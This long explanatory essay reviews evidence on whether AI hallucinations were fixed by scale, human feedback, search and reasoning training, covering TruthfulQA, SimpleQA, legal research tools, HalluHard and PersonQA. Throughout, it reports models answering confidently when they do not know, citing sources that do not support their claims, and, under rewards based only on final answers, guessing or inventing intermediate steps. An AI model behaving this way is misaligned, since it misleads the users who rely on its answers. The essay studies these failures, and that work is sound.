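Lin and colleagues started from two reasons why a model might answer falsely. The first is that it hasn't learned well enough from its training text. For example, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 instead of 152,643. A larger model might learn multiplication better. The second reason is that some falsehoods are common in the training text, and a model that learns the text better becomes more likely to repeat them. Lin and colleagues call these imitative falsehoods.

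They wrote 817 questions to provoke such errors, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true but useless reply, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Other models followed the same pattern. In GPT-Neo/J, a similar family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. With that prompt, it was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human's.

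The human score came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions and, unlike the models, could use the internet. Lin and colleagues counted "I don't know" as truthful, so a small model could score well without saying anything useful. Evasive answers don't fully explain why larger models scored worse, because larger models also did worse when they had to choose from a list of answers.

Another worry is that the questions were confusing. When compiling just over half of them, the team discarded any question that GPT-3 consistently got right, which could have favoured odd wording. To check, they turned each question into ordinary trivia or common sense by changing one to three words. Larger models were more truthful on these versions, although they were less truthful on the original questions about popular misconceptions.

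Lin and colleagues thought that making GPT-3 five times larger was unlikely to improve its score dramatically. They considered scale most promising when combined with other methods, including human feedback training. So by 2021, researchers already had some evidence that scale alone would not be enough.

### The promise of InstructGPT

The first large test of that ingredient went well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps:

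1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to copy these answers.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. The language model wrote its own answers, the reward model scored them, and an automatic procedure adjusted the language model to raise its scores. This is reinforcement learning.

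The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained with human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger at 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up content in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

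Someone who saw this error rate halve after one round of human feedback could reasonably expect a few more rounds to nearly eliminate it. But in both tests the model had access to the right answer. In a summary, the answer is in the prompt. For a popular misconception, the training text usually contains both the myth and the correction, so human feedback only has to steer the model towards the correction. Neither test covered facts that rarely appear in the training text, such as an obscure person's birthday.

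The summarizing result also covered only a small part of what people used the model for. Summaries and questions about a supplied text made up about 7% of a sample of customers' prompts, compared with 12% for open questions. Ouyang and colleagues listed making up facts among the simple mistakes that InstructGPT still made.

### Schulman's case for reinforcement learning

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on InstructGPT, made the best argument that human feedback could help with obscure facts too. He presented it in a 2023 talk, which The Decoder summarizes. The argument begins with a problem in the first step of the recipe, where the model copies human answers.

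Suppose a contractor writes that the genre of *Star Wars* is science fiction. The model almost certainly learned this in pretraining, so the example trains it to state a fact it already has. Now suppose the contractor writes that the spin-off film about Han Solo is called *Solo*, and the film never came up in pretraining. The model can't connect this answer to anything it has learned, so the example trains it to give a film title when it has no information about what the title is. This teaches the model to hallucinate, even though the contractor's answer is correct.

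The contractor can't avoid this, because nobody has a list of what the model knows. Writing "I don't know" to the harder questions would be no safer, since it could teach the model to withhold facts it has. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* argues more generally that a model will become overconfident if it copies someone who knows more than it does, and underconfident if it copies someone who knows less. Schulman predicted that small models would hallucinate more if developers trained them on ChatGPT's answers, then a popular way to save money.

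Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the model writes its own answers and then receives a score. Goldberg (2023) expands on Schulman's argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and suggests a possible scoring scheme: a high score for a right answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know", and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3. If the model has a 90% chance of being right, answering earns 0.6 points on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3). If it has a 60% chance, answering loses 0.6 points on average. These scores encourage the model to answer when its chance of being right is above 75% and to abstain when it is below, even if nobody knows which facts the model has.

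This only works if something inside the model indicates how likely it is to be right. Schulman thought something did, at least for simple questions. Habib's prediction of a fix within a year relied on the same idea, and OpenAI's calibration measurements of GPT-4 support it, at least for multiple-choice questions. So the optimists of 2023 had a coherent plan. Pretraining would supply both the facts and a sense of which facts were missing, and reinforcement learning would teach the model to use that sense.

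Some readers of Goldberg's essay objected that if training adjusts all of a model's parameters, the *Solo* example might simply teach it the name of the film. Goldberg allows for this but points out that memorizing one title doesn't help with the next question. Developers want the model to generalize from its examples, and this one teaches it to answer whether or not it knows the answer. This seems logically right to me, though neither side measured how large the effect is.

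Another reader noted that, in a chart from the InstructGPT paper, models trained only to copy human answers hallucinated less than those also trained with reinforcement learning. A third replied that this was true only of the largest model. The chart counts against the view that reinforcement learning always reduces hallucination. But Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination on tasks with a supplied text, where the model doesn't have to judge what it remembers, so their result provides little evidence for or against Schulman's argument.

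### What the raters could reward

Schulman explained what reinforcement learning could do with the right scores, and he acknowledged that OpenAI's scores were far from that. The reward model learned only which of two answers people preferred, with no reliable measure of how much better it was. Goldberg's scheme requires a wrong answer to score much lower than "I don't know", and a ranking doesn't record the size of that gap.

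In a simplified example, suppose raters prefer a confident answer to "I don't know" unless they notice that it is false, and they notice 80% of false answers. If the model has a 40% chance of being right, its answer is both wrong and caught 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8). Raters therefore prefer the confident answer in 52% of comparisons, even though it is more likely to be wrong than right. If they notice only half of false answers, they prefer even a randomly guessed birthday slightly more than half the time. Raters who notice every error would still favour answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

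Raters often lack the information to check a claim. Schulman said that human feedback training relies on people's approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". On the podcast Talk RL, he said he worried less about random mistakes by raters than about consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers. More ratings can make up for random mistakes, but a consistent bias remains. Developers can tell raters to reward brevity, but raters will find it harder to reward accuracy when they can't tell which answer is accurate.

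More detailed ratings didn't help much either. In one OpenAI project, raters spent up to half an hour comparing two answers and also scored them on qualities such as factual accuracy. Schulman said the team got little benefit from these extra scores and ended up using only the final preference. He expected false statements to be "challenging to fully fix".

Long answers are also difficult because they tend to mix true and false claims. If a program has one mistake in 100 lines, a single rating of the whole program doesn't identify the faulty line. Raters also can't reward "I don't know" unless the model sometimes produces it. Goldberg suggests first training the model on some examples of that answer, but warns that it might then give it too often.

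### Testing scale on obscure facts

The early tests did not show how models would do on facts that are hard to recall. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA to measure this. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that doesn't change over time. One is about which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). Two people had to arrive at the same answer independently before a question was included.

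The questions are deliberately hard. Their writers could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. The results therefore overstate how often models err on everyday questions, and may do so most for OpenAI's models. Comparing a company's smaller and larger models is more informative. The last column below uses Artificial Analysis's definition, which leaves out the questions the model got right.

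| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (smaller) | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Opus (larger) | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini (smaller) | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 99% |
| GPT-4o (larger) | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 98% |

In both families, the larger model got more than four times as many questions right, so the people who expected scale to add knowledge were correct. But scale didn't consistently reduce false answers. GPT-4o gave a third fewer than GPT-4o mini, while Opus gave nearly twice as many as Haiku.

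The reason is that the wrong-answer rate is the product of two things:

wrong-answer rate = (share of questions not answered correctly) × (hallucination rate)

A larger model knows more, so it lacks the answer less often, but scale doesn't reliably reduce how often a model answers when it doesn't know. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both almost never abstained, so GPT-4o's extra knowledge led directly to fewer errors. Opus knew more than Haiku but answered much more often when it didn't know, so it made more errors overall.

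Whether Opus is an improvement over Haiku depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If one wrong answer cancels out one right answer, Opus scores only slightly higher, at −13.4 to Haiku's −14.5. If a wrong answer does even 7% more harm than a right answer does good, Haiku scores higher. Both scores are negative, so a model that always said "I don't know" would do better on these questions than either of them.

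Size is probably not the reason Opus abstained less often, or at least not the only one, since developers may train their smaller and larger models differently. Comparing different companies' models also suggests that training matters a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later Anthropic model, abstained on 35% of the questions and GPT-4o on 1%, but their shares of correct answers were much closer (29% and 38%).

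In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a model built largely by further scaling up text prediction. It got many more SimpleQA questions right than GPT-4o, but still got more than a third wrong. That same month, Marcus (2025) reported in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that Grok 3 had given him a confident account of a significant earthquake in Billings, Montana, that never happened. According to Elon Musk, xAI had used 15 times as much computing power for Grok 3 as for Grok 2. Marcus's example shows that the added computing power had not eliminated hallucinations, though it doesn't show how often Grok 3 was wrong.

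Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions, and from the disagreements they estimated that about 3% of the test is faulty, mostly because a question is ambiguous or good sources conflict. Even a model that always answered correctly might therefore barely meet the 3% limit that AdamK proposed on Manifold. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, would be a fairer basis for such a bet.

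### Knowing and abstaining

Wei and colleagues also tested how well models' confidence matches their accuracy after human feedback training. They asked each model the same question 100 times and found that answers it repeated more often were more likely to be right. They also asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. The models consistently overstated it, but they were more accurate when their stated confidence was higher. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini on both measures.

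So Habib was right that models contain much of the necessary information, and some of it survives human feedback training. But GPT-4o still attempted 99% of the questions and got most of them wrong. Fully restoring its calibration wouldn't change this by itself, because a perfectly calibrated model that always answers makes as many false statements as a badly calibrated one with the same knowledge. Developers also have to train the model to decline to answer when its confidence is low, and ratings that favour confident answers train it to answer anyway.

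A model that never abstains must know the answers to 99% of the questions people ask to get its wrong-answer rate down to 1%. The last few percent include facts that are missing from the training text, which making the model larger can't supply. A model that knows only 60% of the answers could also reach 1% by abstaining on 39 of every 40 questions it can't answer, if it could reliably tell which those were.

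## The second expected fix: search and retrieved documents

Retrieval, which developers often call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets a model look up facts it never learned in training. By the end of 2023, companies selling legal research software were already announcing that retrieval kept their products from hallucinating.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares retrieval to answering questions with the book open. A model asked when a court decided an obscure case may produce a realistic but wrong year. If the court record is in the prompt, the model only has to copy the year. The answer can also link to the record, so the reader can check it.

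Search works very well on short factual questions. GPT-4o got 38% of SimpleQA right from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 90% for GPT-4o with search and 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. Since about 3% of the questions are faulty, there is little left to gain. SimpleQA has been public since 2024, so some searches may have found pages that quote its answers, but that probably doesn't explain most of the 52-point jump. The prediction that search would fix hallucination was largely right for questions with one short, published answer.

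Models with search make more errors on harder questions. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for three leading models on tasks that required finding and combining information from the web. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8%, GPT-5 77.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 73.2%. All three did worse on factual questions without search, and Opus scored only 30.6%. Search helped most where the model could answer least without it, but even the best model failed on about one task in six.

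### Where errors get in

A retrieval system works in five steps, and each can introduce an error:

1. The user asks a question, which may contain a mistake. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered a real case that another judge had decided.
2. A program searches a collection of documents. Many systems convert the question and the documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then look for the closest match. Similar text can still be irrelevant. When the question was about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated idea.
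3. The program selects passages to put in the prompt, and these may be out of date. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law from a real case that no court had overturned, but the case described a standard that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022.
4. The model writes an answer and may misread the passage. A tool from Westlaw, another legal research service, wrote that a court had recognized players' rights to what they created in the game *Second Life*. The passage was describing an announcement by the company that the player was suing.
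5. The product shows citations, which may not support the answer. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim cites the real SimpleQA paper, which says that the answers should not change over time.

A better language model mainly helps with the fourth step. It may also write better searches, but it can't find a document that the search engine doesn't cover. Citations help only readers who open them, and a link to a real document can make a false answer more convincing to everyone else.

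### Legal tools sold as hallucination-free

LexisNexis, which makes Lexis+ AI, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, a startup that Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, said that its assistant "does not make up facts". In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval had cut hallucinations in the company's Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". These products were already on sale, so the claims could be tested immediately.

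Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, did so in spring 2024. They publicly registered 202 questions before running the test, so they couldn't pick only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, or answered correctly without citing legal authority. Another grader, working only from the written rules, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

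| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the questions each tool didn't properly answer, and this changes the ranking. Ask Practical Law AI seems about as safe as Lexis+ AI when all questions are counted, but its complete answers were wrong or badly sourced nearly half the time. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, so it often had nothing relevant to use.

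Westlaw's answers also averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include an error. If Lexis+ AI had written answers of that length at its existing error rate per word, about 26% of them would have contained a hallucination. Length may therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two.

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without search. This probably overstates their advantage, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages answers like "I don't know". The comparison also can't isolate the effect of retrieval, since the tools differed from GPT-4 in other ways.

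The questions were deliberately difficult, and nobody outside the companies knows what lawyers usually ask, so we can't conclude that a lawyer using Lexis+ AI would get a hallucination 17% of the time. But a tool that had nearly eliminated hallucinations should hallucinate on only a few of 202 hard questions. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 34, and Westlaw's tool on about 67.

LexisNexis could defend its slogan by defining hallucination narrowly, as linking to invented documents, because its tool links to real ones. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, would pass the same test. After the evaluation, LexisNexis released a new version and said, "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Most lawyers would have understood the advertising to promise much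 more. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after the first results came out.

The products also failed at different steps. Poor search contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Of the Westlaw hallucinations, 61% involved a reasoning error, often about a document that seemed relevant. A better search engine would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool.

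The results are now old. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave an error range of 17% to 33% for legal research systems, but those figures describe software from spring 2024, and both the language models and the products have changed since then. HalluHard offers some newer evidence. It takes most of its legal questions from Magesh and colleagues but tests general-purpose models instead of the legal tools.

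### HalluHard: longer answers and real sources

Fan and colleagues, mostly at the Swiss university EPFL, wanted a test that would stay hard even with search. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. A second model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three turns. They prompted the model to cite a source for its factual claims, except on programming questions.

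An automatic judge then takes five claims from each answer. For each claim, it searches for the cited source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists as cited and supports the claim. The claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. In programming, the judge searches the whole answer for software packages, functions or installation commands that don't exist. To save money, the team used 100 opening questions in each of the other three fields, which gave up to 1,500 claims per model and field.

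| Field | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by less than a third for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law with search than without it, and Opus did slightly worse on programming. The averages are hard to interpret because they combine the share of false claims in three fields with the share of flawed answers in the fourth.

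These rates are much higher than a typical user would see, partly because the questions are obscure and partly because the judge is strict. In law, for example, a claim fails if the source supports only part of it, or if the citation has the wrong year. But a claim passes if the judge can't open the source.

The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims about research papers, and the judge agreed with them 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while they agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. If all of the judge's disagreements were in the same direction, a measured rate of 30% could really be 18% or 42%. This is unlikely, but the judge still makes enough errors that small differences between models mean little.

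The most useful result is about what kind of error remains. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with invented or wrongly cited references from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. The share that failed the check for support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The second pair of figures seems to include the first, because the judging instructions automatically fail the content of a claim whose source doesn't exist. Subtracting one from the other gives a rough breakdown:

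| Model, research questions | No such source as cited | Real source that doesn't support the claim | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 45.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 45.2% | 48.4% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2's invented references, but the share of claims citing a real source that didn't support them stayed almost unchanged. Readers will find these unsupported claims harder to catch. A reader can find out in a few seconds that a paper doesn't exist, but may have to read a whole paper to find out that it doesn't say what the model claims.

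Some of this may be easy to fix. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Opus, which relied more on encyclopedias. Opus may therefore have done better partly because it could read its sources.

Larger models hallucinated less in this test. Without search, the average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Among Anthropic's models, it fell from 79.5% for Haiku 4.5 to 60.0% for Opus 4.5. But on SimpleQA, Claude 3 Opus made more errors than the smaller Haiku because it abstained less often. Fan and colleagues report that models abstain much less in long answers than on short questions. This is probably why extra knowledge reduced errors more directly in this test.

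Reasoning before answering helped some models, but more reasoning didn't reliably help further. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Opus stayed at about 45% whether it reasoned a little or a lot, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better on average than its ordinary one. Fan and colleagues suggest that models that reason more write longer answers with more references, and so have more chances to make errors. But since the rate is per claim, longer answers would raise it only if the additional claims were less reliable than the others.

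Errors also spread within a conversation. Hallucination rates rose in later turns in the three fields that required citations, and about 4% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared. In programming the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models answered that they didn't know more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than when asked about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues think a model usually has some trace of a real item, which makes it more likely to guess. A product that searches only when the model seems unsure may therefore skip the search when the model has only partial information.

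### Answers about the news

News should suit retrieval better than law or medicine. Recent events can't be in the training text, so the model has to search, and the answer is often a name or number in a single article. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with search for two weeks in February 2026. Its 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, came from BBC reports published the day they were asked.

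Four of the six chatbots got more than 90% right, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6% and Grok 4 at 95.0%. GPT-5 got 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Turning search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. The best earlier systems had scored about 70% to 80% on comparable tasks.

It is also close to a best case, because the BBC is easy to find online and each question listed the right answer among five options. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options in a one-day test, the best systems lost 11 to 13 points. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, which may have slightly raised its own score.

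The chatbots did much worse when a question contained one false detail, such as the wrong person or date. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that accuracy ranged from 70% for Grok 4 to 19% for GPT-5, even though the options now included "insufficient information to answer". Magesh and colleagues had found that legal tools handled false premises fairly well. The news questions may have been harder because the false details were subtle, like those a user might misremember.

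Most errors on the ordinary questions began with the search. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot failed to find a relevant report, and in another 32.7% it found one on the right topic that gave different details. Once a chatbot had the right article, it almost always found the answer. With Westlaw's tool, the main problem was instead misreading, probably because it is much harder to work out what a court decided than to copy a number from a news story.

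The results look far worse for chatbots in the largest test by broadcasters, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, according to ASIS International. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and 81% had some kind of problem, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

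Both figures include problems other than hallucination. The most common significant problem was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. The closest figure to a hallucination rate is the 20% of answers with major accuracy problems, which include outdated information as well as invented details.

Gemini also raised the averages considerably. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers and in fewer than 25% of any other assistant's. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* puts the share of Gemini's answers with a significant problem of any kind at 76%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

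Four months later, Gemini models came first and third in the test by Suzgun and colleagues. Google had released new models in between, but the tests also measured different things. A chatbot can choose the right number from a list but credit it to the wrong broadcaster in a longer answer. The multiple-choice test is better for checking whether search finds a fact, and the journalists' ratings are closer to what a reader sees.

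### Invented citations in court

Some people who rely on these answers at work have put invented material in court filings. The main public count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation. It leaves out most cases in which one side merely accused the other of this.

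The count of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put it at 129 in about May 2025. It had reached 1,545 by 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Vaquill, a company whose blog tracks the database, reports 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The database has added about five entries a day since June, although some may concern older decisions.

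These numbers show that many invented citations still reach courts, but they don't measure how often AI tools invent them. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many filings people wrote with AI, and nobody does. The count could rise even as the tools improved if more lawyers used chatbots, judges checked citations more carefully, or Charlotin found more of the decisions. It also excludes fake citations that no court noticed.

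The count is weak evidence about retrieval in particular. Search reduces fake citations more than any other kind of error, and some of these filings may have come from chatbots that didn't search. Others may have come from people who had a link to the source and never opened it. After the first widely reported case, in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to teach many lawyers to check citations. Two years later, when the database had only about a hundred entries, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

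## The third expected fix: step-by-step reasoning, and what became of basic reasoning errors

Search gives a model facts it lacks, but does little to prevent errors in calculation or reading. Developers hoped that reasoning models would catch such errors themselves. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* claimed that the model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, said that the model seemed to hallucinate less, but added, "We can't say we solved hallucinations."

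### How a reasoning model learns to check its work

An ordinary model starts writing its answer immediately, so an early mistake usually stays in the answer. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps first and can correct the mistake there.

OpenAI has published few details of how it trained o1, and *o1 a technical primer* tries to infer some of them from what the model can do. More is known about open models such as DeepSeek-R1. The usual recipe has four steps:

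1. Developers train a language model on examples of long worked solutions, so that it starts out writing in steps.
2. The model makes many attempts at problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result.
3. The program scores each attempt, often by its final answer alone.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to make the kinds of steps that led to right answers more likely.

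If a model reaches the right answer more often when it checks its work, training makes it check more often, and nobody has to tell it to.

This seems to be roughly what happened at OpenAI. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman says he had waited a long time to see a model back out of a mistake, and had begun to think he never would because these models only predict the next word. Then a model trained in the new way beat all the team's specialized mathematics systems. When it got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and tried another approach.

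### Problems that more steps can solve

In the same interview, Noam Brown, who built poker programs before joining OpenAI, explained which problems benefit. A Sudoku puzzle is hard to solve but easy to check, so anyone with enough time can try possibilities until one works. By contrast, someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan won't find it by thinking for two years. (Brown then admitted that he didn't know it.)

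Suppose a model solves a puzzle on 20% of its attempts and can always recognize a correct solution. Ten independent attempts raise its chance of success to 89% (1 − 0.8^10). Now suppose someone asks it for a birthday that never appeared in its training text. If it considers ten different dates, there is a 2.7% chance that one of them is right, but it has no way to identify which one, so its final answer is no more likely to be right than a single guess (1 in 365).

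Many facts fall between these cases. The model has learned something relevant but doesn't recall it at once, and writing out related facts may help. On SimpleQA, o1 got 47% right, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. Reasoning may not account for the whole gain, since the two models may differ in other ways. Even if it does, the gain is small compared with the gain from search, which raised GPT-4o's score to 90%.

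### The PersonQA result

Two of OpenAI's later reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, made more false statements than o1 on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about people. OpenAI (2025) reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3, 48% for o4-mini and 16% for o1 in the newer models' system card, a report on safety tests published that April.

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) |
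|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others, assuming that OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is the share of all questions answered wrongly. The system card isn't explicit about this. If the rate instead excludes questions a model declined to answer, o1 attempted about 56% of PersonQA and o3 about 88%. Either way, o3 answered a much larger share of the questions than o1.

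OpenAI's explanation is that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more right answers and more wrong ones. This fits the PersonQA results, where o3 answered 29 more questions per 100 than o1 did, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, similarly told Axios that such models hallucinate more because they "take more swings at the plate". But this doesn't explain why o3 attempted more answers than o1, and OpenAI said that it needed more research to understand the cause.

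OpenAI also says that smaller models know less and so tend to hallucinate more. This accounts well for the gap between o4-mini and o3. When they lacked the right answer, they gave a wrong one about equally often (75% of the time for o4-mini and 80% for o3), but o4-mini lacked it far more often. Knowing less can't explain why o3 hallucinated more than o1, since o3 got more questions right. Small models can also have low hallucination rates, as OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, did on PersonQA (14.8%).

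A third explanation is that the training rewarded only final answers. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that models hallucinated far more on three tests, including TruthfulQA, after training with reinforcement learning or on long worked solutions. The researchers sorted 200 errors by hand and traced most of them to a wrong intermediate step. They suspect the reward is to blame, because an attempt that invents a fact but reaches the right answer scores as well as one with sound steps. Such a reward could also explain o3's willingness to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know".

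This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because some models trained with such rewards hallucinate less than before. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) finds that hallucination generally fell when developers trained models first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. DeepSeek, for example, reported that R1 did better on SimpleQA. Hallucination rose when developers used only one of the two stages. The models that got worse tended to have confidence that no longer matched their accuracy.

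Researchers still disagree about whether reasoning models generally hallucinate more than ordinary models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that they can do worse on simple tasks that don't need reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) says the question is debated for models with full training. It also says that longer reasoning does not reliably make answers more factual, which matches the uneven results on HalluHard. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) tries to address the third explanation by rewarding small models for individual steps.

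The PersonQA result also deserves less weight than the press gave it. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had shared no further details of the test, and doubted that the result justified dozens of headlines. On SimpleQA, which anyone can inspect, the wrong-answer rate was 44% for o1 and 51% for o3, a much smaller increase than on PersonQA. Still, if reasoning cured false claims about the world, the rate should have fallen sharply.

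### Two forecasts about silly mistakes

Reasoning training was more likely to fix basic reasoning errors, where the model already has the information it needs. People were already arguing about these errors before ChatGPT. In January 2020 Marcus published a list of failures by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When a prompt described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five.

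In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried nine of the failed prompts on a new version of GPT-3. His Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* counts five to seven of the answers as right. He also tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored the new version 4.5 out of 6. He concluded that each failure Marcus found "gets corrected within a year or two", and expected the same for image generators' mistakes. A reader, Vitor, thought that truly solving the problem with images would take something close to human-level AI, and the two made a three-year bet.

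Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He accepted that many of his examples no longer worked but said that the general problems remained. He thought that language models on their own were "inherently weak" at understanding the physical and psychological world, and would stay that way unless developers combined them with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. He offered to bet that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis could find lots of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access.

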